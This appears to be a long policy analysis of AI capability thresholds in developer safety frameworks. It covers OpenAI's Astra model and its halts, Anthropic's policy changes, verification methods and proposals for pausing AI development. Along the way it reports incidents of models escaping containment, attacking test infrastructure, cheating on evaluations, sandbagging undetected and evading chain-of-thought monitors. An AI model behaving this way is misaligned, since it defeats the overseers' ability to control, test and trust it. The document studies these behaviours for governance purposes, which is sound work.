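OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity:

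- With tools but no human help, it can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.)
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought this threshold sounded extremely high, but a model reached it about 16 months after OpenAI published it.

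On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised stricter isolation, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

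OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

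This is strong evidence of danger, but it does not settle whether the results meet the threshold as worded. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI published no score at which a model becomes Critical. Another assessor could have waited for more evidence. To its credit, OpenAI resolved the doubt against its own commercial interest, but a company under more pressure could have used the same vague wording to reach the opposite conclusion.

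### What the threshold made OpenAI do

The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It continued training and tests that met the new controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

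OpenAI can defend this under its own rules. In August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed the Critical finding, it considered the safeguards ready. But a developer that controls the date of the official finding can always delay it until it considers its safeguards ready. To prevent this, drafters could make the consequence take effect on the day the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

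OpenAI limited advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first, and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests that used tricks to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the rest to OpenAI's other filters. OpenAI also built a test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

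OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, although one safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, worked less well on it than on its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to underperform on tests, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to misbehave than its predecessor, and its other tests suggested that it was less inclined to.

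The framework was also out of date. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a revision, which was to cover training as well as release, only on 18 August, after the warning about Astra, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

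### Score or incident?

OpenAI halted work again in late September. On 20 September an internal research model, supposedly cut off from the internet, had found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had welcomed the "safety drills" in OpenAI's original framework, and the failed shutdown seems like the sort of problem a drill should find.

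| Halt in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access; reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls | Capability tests |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The incident, along with Astra's test results |
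| Late September | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | The escape on 20 September |

Only the August pause on Astra began with a capability result. The causes overlap a little. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's results for its general slowdown, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The halts after incidents were also broader. The September halt covered OpenAI's most capable models, while the August pause covered only some activities with one model.

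This isn't surprising, because an incident is much harder to dispute than a test score. But relying on incidents is a poor safety policy, since one has to happen before the developer acts. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and the harm was limited. But for dangers like engineered pathogens, the first incident could be the catastrophe that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

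OpenAI's next step relied less on thresholds. On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines under which a team should document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. A colleague then writes a report attacking the argument, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run, according to 卜's Chinese account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Training should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. This alert rule is close to a bright line, but the rest is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the reviewers decide case by case what counts as safe enough.

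### Anthropic's record

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It has since changed both that promise and its thresholds. In late 2024, for example, it changed autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint, and it later replaced its threshold for automated research with one based on a doubling of the pace of progress.

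The best test of Anthropic's policy came in May 2025, when the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. OpenAI acted on the same basis with Astra. In both cases, the threshold in practice was the point at which the developer no longer had enough evidence to rule out the danger, well before there was any proof of it.

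OpenAI then confirmed its suspicion in 25 days, while Anthropic was still in Karnofsky's grey zone more than nine months later. Testers can let a model attack real software in a controlled setting and see whether the attack works, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon. A threshold for hacking can therefore be much closer to a bright line than one for pathogens.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. The grey zone was one reason for the change, but Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

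Anthropic could have given the first reason just as well in 2023, when it made the promise. A pause that applies only if rivals also pause may well be the better policy, but it is a much weaker commitment. The second reason is more convincing, because Anthropic learned about the grey zone by trying to apply its own threshold.

Anthropic still uses thresholds for biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers existing chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

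The Astra case gives some support to this doubt, although it concerns hacking. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the first sign that Astra might be Critical came from tests of Astra itself. OpenAI then had to strengthen security around a model that already existed, which a buffer is meant to prevent.

### Whether a line that moves is still a line

Critics can argue that a threshold was never a bright line if the developer changes it when a model reaches it. For example, according to SaferAI's researchers, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of hacking. xAI left them out of the final framework, published that August. Nine months after it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic similarly gave up its promise to pause. If companies can do this, outsiders can learn from a threshold what a company intends today,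 but not what it will do under pressure.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in 2025 does not fit this pattern. The framework had included a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anybody to act on a belief contrary to their own interests, but OpenAI had not placed any model at that level, so it did not drop the threshold to avoid a halt. The change could still have been a mistake, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing.

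Defenders of the revisions can reply that the people who set these thresholds knew very little about the models they would apply to. OpenAI's original framework focused on release, while the incidents of 2026 happened inside the company during training and testing. Leaving the framework unchanged would have failed to address that danger. It would also be odd to hold a company to a threshold that everyone now considers badly placed.

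The thresholds also led developers to adopt some safeguards earlier. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools once it could not rule out the Critical level, and it estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Hugging Face incident was also pushing OpenAI to tighten its safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of the wider tightening was due to the threshold. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is clearer evidence of a threshold's effect, because no comparable incident had pushed Anthropic to act.

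Both arguments are partly right because they concern different parts of a threshold. Replacing a test that has become too easy, or extending safeguards to training, preserves the threshold's original purpose. Weakening the consequence when a model is close to triggering it defeats that purpose, even if the reasons are good. OpenAI kept its definition and declared that Astra had met it, but applied the consequence leniently. Anthropic changed the consequence. So far, thresholds have worked fairly well for triggering safeguards, which is roughly the use that experts in the Oxford and OECD survey preferred, but badly for triggering halts.

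SaferAI's researchers point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes such a record, which helps but does not prevent bad changes. A stricter rule would let developers tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only for models whose training had not yet begun. Developers could still correct a threshold that proved too strict, but not for the model that had just reached it.

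## How outsiders could verify that a threshold has not been crossed

OpenAI alone tested Astra, interpreted the results and announced the verdict. An outsider checking such a verdict would need to know whether the score reflects what the model can really do, whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether the developer has a more capable model that it has not declared. All three checks are necessary because a company could be honest about any two of these points and still have crossed the threshold.

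### Is the score a true measure of the model?

The most common cause of a misleadingly low score is under-elicitation, where testers fail to get the model's best performance. The shortfall can be large. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index despite having the same pretraining loss, presumably because of further training. That is more than a year's progress for the best open-weight models on a similar index. A tester with two weeks and better prompts could not have turned GPT-4o into o1, so 15.5 points is closer to an upper limit on the shortfall than to a typical one. But someone who stole the weights and had plenty of computing power might be able to, so a threshold for weapons has to allow for that.

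Sandbagging means scoring low on purpose, and either the model or its developer can do it. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. OpenAI has since reported that Astra could underperform on instruction without its monitors detecting it, so the lack of evidence for spontaneous sandbagging is now less reassuring. The developer has a more obvious motive than the model to sandbag if a high score would halt its work.

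Testers who can only send questions and read answers have trouble telling whether a model is unable to do a task or unwilling to. Training the model on similar tasks can help, because it should recover an ability it is hiding much faster than it could learn a new one. Testers can also examine the model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this deeper access, and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

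Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, is now very common in some tests. AISI's latest results, published on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, show that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure also appears in a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

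This is weak evidence that the model's capability scores are wrong. The model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and the figure would be more informative if we knew how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. Alignment evaluations also measure what a model chooses to do, whereas capability tests ask for its best effort. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and this doesn't usually lower their marks. Awareness of a test lowers a capability score only if the model also has a reason to fail and can fail convincingly. But given the 96% figure, testers can no longer count on the model not knowing it is being tested, which used to be one of their protections.

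The finding is much more damaging for limits on propensity, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will get the same results as one that always behaves well.

Anthropic's investigators looked at models' internal activity during automated audits and counted the transcripts in which a suspicion of being tested seemed to shape a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these made up 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because nobody can correct the audit results without that estimate.

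*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 in an environment that tempted them to cheat. When the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment measured the models' conduct rather than their ability. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose the most telling line from an earlier experiment, and calls the result very tentative.

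Scores can also be too high. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. If a model earns its score by cheating, it may be judged to have crossed a threshold for an ability it hasn't shown, although being able to break into the scoring system is also worrying.

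### Is the tested model the one in use?

Inspectors can use a cryptographic hash to check whether a deployed model has the same weights as the one that was tested. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight gives a different hash. Testers can record the hash of the weights they tested, and an inspector can later compare it with the hash of the deployed file. The method is inexpensive and mature, but somebody independent needs access to the deployed file. Developers also change their models often, usually harmlessly, so a mismatch is only a reason to test again. Even when the hashes match, the system's abilities may have changed, because they also depend on the tools around the weights.

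Most of what outsiders can learn depends on how far the company lets them in.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own report | Unreleased models, internal use and training | Whatever staff overlook or the company withholds |
| Commissioned test | The ability of the version supplied | Later versions and other models |
| Audit | Records, security and decisions, as well as models | Changes after the audit and, at the lower levels of assurance, deception |
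| Embedded evaluator | Training and internal use as they happen | Projects outside the agreed access |

Companies know the most about their models and can be candid in their reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Outsiders still have no way to tell how much either limitation matters.

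Even an honest company can miss incidents when it searches its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing evidence for an outsider thus improved the company's own search before the outsider had read any of it. The second search is more reassuring than the first, though it relied on Claude to judge its own conduct.

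Companies can commission independent testers, but the company usually decides which version of the model they can access, for how long, and what they may publish. For instance, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to one week of agent activity. A developer may also keep training a model after the testers finish.

An audit covers the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. At AAL-4, they could rule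 out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced.

Nobody can yet deliver the levels of audit that could catch determined deception. This is a serious problem for any threshold that leads to a halt, since a halt gives a company its strongest reason to deceive an auditor. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in increasing demand for audits. But they admit that the two best levels don't exist yet, which suggests they aren't overselling them.

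The paper also proposes that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that new reviews follow a release or a serious incident. For a capability threshold, an earlier pass could expire when the model is trained further or given a major new tool.

Embedded evaluators could notice such changes without waiting for the next audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but they act for a public authority with legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators would depend on an agreement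 with the company they are watching.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, and an embedded evaluator could likewise know that a model had crossed a threshold but be unable to publish the reasons. A bright line would help because a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" would reveal almost nothing to competitors. The agreement could guarantee evaluators the right to publish that verdict even when the evidence has to stay secret.

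### Audit duties in law

In the United States, federal arrangements for outside checks are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies may therefore choose their auditors before the auditors have common standards to apply.

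Illinois has gone further and will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the duty begins only in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a measure of ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual audits, so an alarm that depended on those audits alone would have to be set at an eighth of the danger level.

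The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts companies' internal testing beyond the law's reach, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). If they are right, the Commission may be unable to examine a model that a developer uses only for its own research, which is the kind of model for which a threshold for automated AI research is most likely to matter.

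### Is there a model that nobody declared?

A domestic regulator can question staff and demand records, but rival states must each assume that the other may be hiding a whole project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared models are what their owners claim, checking the models' test results, accounting for all the work done in known data centres, and making sure that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so excellent tests of declared models would be of little use without a search for undeclared ones.

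The obvious precedent is arms control, where inspectors mostly count objects such as missiles. A missile's range changes little from year to year, and building another takes a factory. AI models are harder to track this way because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and the same weights may be able to do more next year with better tools. Most proposals would therefore have inspectors count chips. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the agency's methods to see what could carry over.

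Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that computing power has far more legitimate uses than nuclear material, which makes chips harder to police. A developer can use the same data centre to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

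Some agreements would be easier to check than others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers five families of possible agreements. In a summary, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reports that those resembling older deals on sensitive information and dual-use resources are about as verifiable as the older deals were. A limit on what a model can do has no close precedent of this kind. A Lawfare article that builds on the same research describes verification for AI as harder than in most other fields, but possible.

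#### Checking declared data centres

The simplest tool is a register of how chips are used. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart distinguish a low-detail register, which lists each job's size, model and project, from a detailed one. They think an operator could probably falsify the low-detail register. The detailed one records the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training, so an inspector can repeat part of a training run and check whether the results match.

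A register is useful only if it is complete. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device calculates a hash of all the data that enters or leaves, and the inspector receives only the hashes.
2. The operator stores the original data.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
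4. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

With 3,200 random checks, an inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. Nobody has built the device yet, though its inventors think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not prevent the work itself or do anything about undeclared sites.

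*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines permanent on-site inspectors with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Where these cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The draft compares this to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a government inspector is present. This would work with today's technology, but any weakness in the measurements would be very expensive for the country under inspection, because its chips would have to sit idle.

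#### Proving a score without revealing the model

No state is likely to hand its best model to a rival for testing, and the rival will not want to reveal the test. One possible solution is a sealed computer that both sides have examined. The owner loads the weights, the inspector loads the test, and the computer releases only the score, the hash of the weights and a digital signature. The hash links the score to the model running in the data centre. Baker and colleagues outline a version that relies on security features inside AI chips. Such features are already common in some forms, but the researchers think much more research is needed before they can withstand a determined state.

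Both sides would have to trust the computer and the factories that made its parts. Cryptographic proofs would avoid much of this problem because they are purely mathematical. They can show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs, but for very large models the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

Even a perfect certificate would show only that a particular model got a particular score. METR adapts its test setup to new models, but testers could not do this with a sealed computer that runs a fixed test. If the model was sandbagging, the certificate would accurately report a score that understated the model's ability. States would therefore need to agree on an elicitation procedure before sealing the computer, or let a few trusted testers work inside a secure facility.

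The methods differ greatly in how soon states could use them.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A hidden project or false declaration, if somebody talks | Usable now |
| National intelligence | The same, without the other state's consent | Usable now, but hard for third parties to check |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now |
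| Repeating declared training runs | Whether a run produced the declared model | Proposal with unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Whether declared work matches the data going in and out | Designs |
| Power and other sensors | Whether declared jobs account for all the chips' work | Proposal |
| Security features in chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Basic versions common, not yet secure enough |

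#### Finding hidden data centres

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026) calls undeclared facilities "dark compute" and treats detecting them as a critical challenge. Inspectors would have some advantages, because almost all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that tracking new chips from the factory onwards is feasible.

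Chips already in use are more of a problem. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

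Satellites can find most data centres with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is conspicuous on such a small building. In one open-source study, a classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

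An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that during real training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. One with 1,000 would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in the same time. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶, so a site of the larger size, near the limit of what satellites can find, could train a very capable model within a year if its owners had methods as good as Anthropic's.

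Research into better methods is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Many ideas that work at this scale fail at a larger one, so a secret project would eventually need bigger experiments. The researchers may be easier to find than the computers, and Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of them matter for frontier AI, at least until AI does most of the research.

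### A worked case: the undeclared model

Suppose two rival states have agreed that neither will run a model that completes task set T in at least half of its attempts. State A suspects that State B has such a model and has not declared it, but B denies this.

A would probably begin with the chip accounts. Suppose sales and production records suggest that B has the equivalent of two million H100s, but B's register lists 1.9 million. The missing 100,000 (5%) might be broken, misrecorded or in a secret data centre, where they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. The accounts alone could rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations within a year only if the gap were smaller than about 8,000 chips, or 0.4% of the total, and few inventories are that accurate.

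A could then look for the site. A large building with unusual cooling and a constant power demand would be suspicious, but it might be used to mine cryptocurrency. Searching for smaller sites would produce too many false alarms. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, so a method that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would produce 100 to 300 false suspects.

B's declared models might also provide evidence of a hidden project. If they improve faster than the declared training can explain, B may be using discoveries from such a project, or its researchers may have made unusually good progress without one.

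A whistleblower could reveal far more, since one person might know the location, the size of the model and its test results. Scher suggests offering rewards and asylum for the informant's family. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. State A would still have to consider whether the informant was mistaken or had been sent by State B. It might also be unable to show its evidence to other states without exposing the informant.

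All of this could justify an inspection, but to show that a model passes T, inspectors would have to find the weights and run the test with proper elicitation. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for giving inspectors access. It lets members demand short-notice inspections of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, which suggests that states are wary of the political consequences.

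If the inspectors find the model and it completes 70% of T, they have shown that B crossed the threshold. Finding only idle chips doesn't show that B stayed below it, because B could have moved or deleted the weights. A can then, at best, use the number of chips still unaccounted for to estimate an upper limit on how capable a hidden model could be, and that limit will rise as training becomes more efficient.

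B could also refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusal to cooperate can count as a presumed violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. This may be the most useful lesson from arms control for bright lines, because everyone can see whether B let the inspectors in by the deadline, even if the parties dispute for months whether a hidden model passes T.

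## Proposals to halt development at a threshold

Inspectors can do little until the parties have agreed on what must stop when a model crosses a threshold. Proposals for a halt differ in what triggers it, what developers must stop doing, who enforces it and what ends it. The conditions for ending a halt usually get the least attention, although they determine whether it lasts for weeks or decades.

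### The 2023 letter and the Global Call

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. No leading developer announced a pause in response. The letter did not specify how to measure power, so a willing developer could not have told whether a smaller model with better training was allowed.

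In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the idea made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly. He compares slowing down to work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but the signatories also wanted shared standards and auditors, which depend less on having capable models to study. American companies were still waiting for minimum standards in December 2026.

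*Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority over projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It did not specify the threshold.

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent supporters. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Their examples include a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, which limits use, and a ban on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission, which limits capability. The campaign left governments to choose the lines and cut-offs, which made the call easy to sign but postponed the hardest work. In early December 2026, the US and China still had no published agreement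 on a single line.

### A treaty that caps training compute

The most exact proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, together outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models.

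The cap is a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and some open-weight models of 2025 already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they consider a cap that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They limit compute because inspectors can find and count the chips.

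The thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. An unmonitored cluster of that size could pass 10²² operations without approval in about 18 days, but it would need five years to reach 10²⁴.

Better training methods would undermine this limit. If training efficiency kept improving at the rates Epoch AI estimates, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ within about two and a half to eight years. The treaty therefore also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence. This restriction is probably the treaty's weakest part, because many past innovations needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and the treaty would let anyone own 16.

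The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the treaty. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a project if necessary. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The drafters admit that governments do not yet have the political will for this. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up America's technological lead and many useful applications of AI, and that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they expect fewer than on the current path.

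### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, would pause AI research before a treaty is agreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for doing so as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international deal, such as the draft treaty or the project's own Plan A. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

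*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes what the US government could do alone. The government could begin with a temporary pause, enforced by requiring companies to use all their computing power for running models for customers. This requirement is crude but easy to check. One of two longer-lasting rules would then replace the pause.

- **Shares of computing power.** A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results of that safety work. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company would not want to publish methods that helped its rivals.
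- **Older models for research.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

The first rule would leave 5% of computing power for everything else. A company that had been spending half of its computing power on capabilities research would face a tenfold cut. In the rough model Kwa uses, this would slow research to about 35% of its previous pace if the number and productivity of researchers stayed the same. Nobody has tested the model with such a large cut, but it suggests that even severe limits on compute would slow research without stopping it.

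Lifland and his co-authors would ideally finish with a limit on risk that independent assessors would enforce, such as requiring a company to cause less than 1% existential risk per month. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, which is more than the 10% chance of extinction that the treaty's drafters call unacceptable. The 1% figure is only an example, but the time period of a risk limit clearly needs to be chosen as carefully as the percentage. The limit would also depend on the subjective estimates that make all risk thresholds hard to apply, as Lifland and his co-authors acknowledge.

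### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

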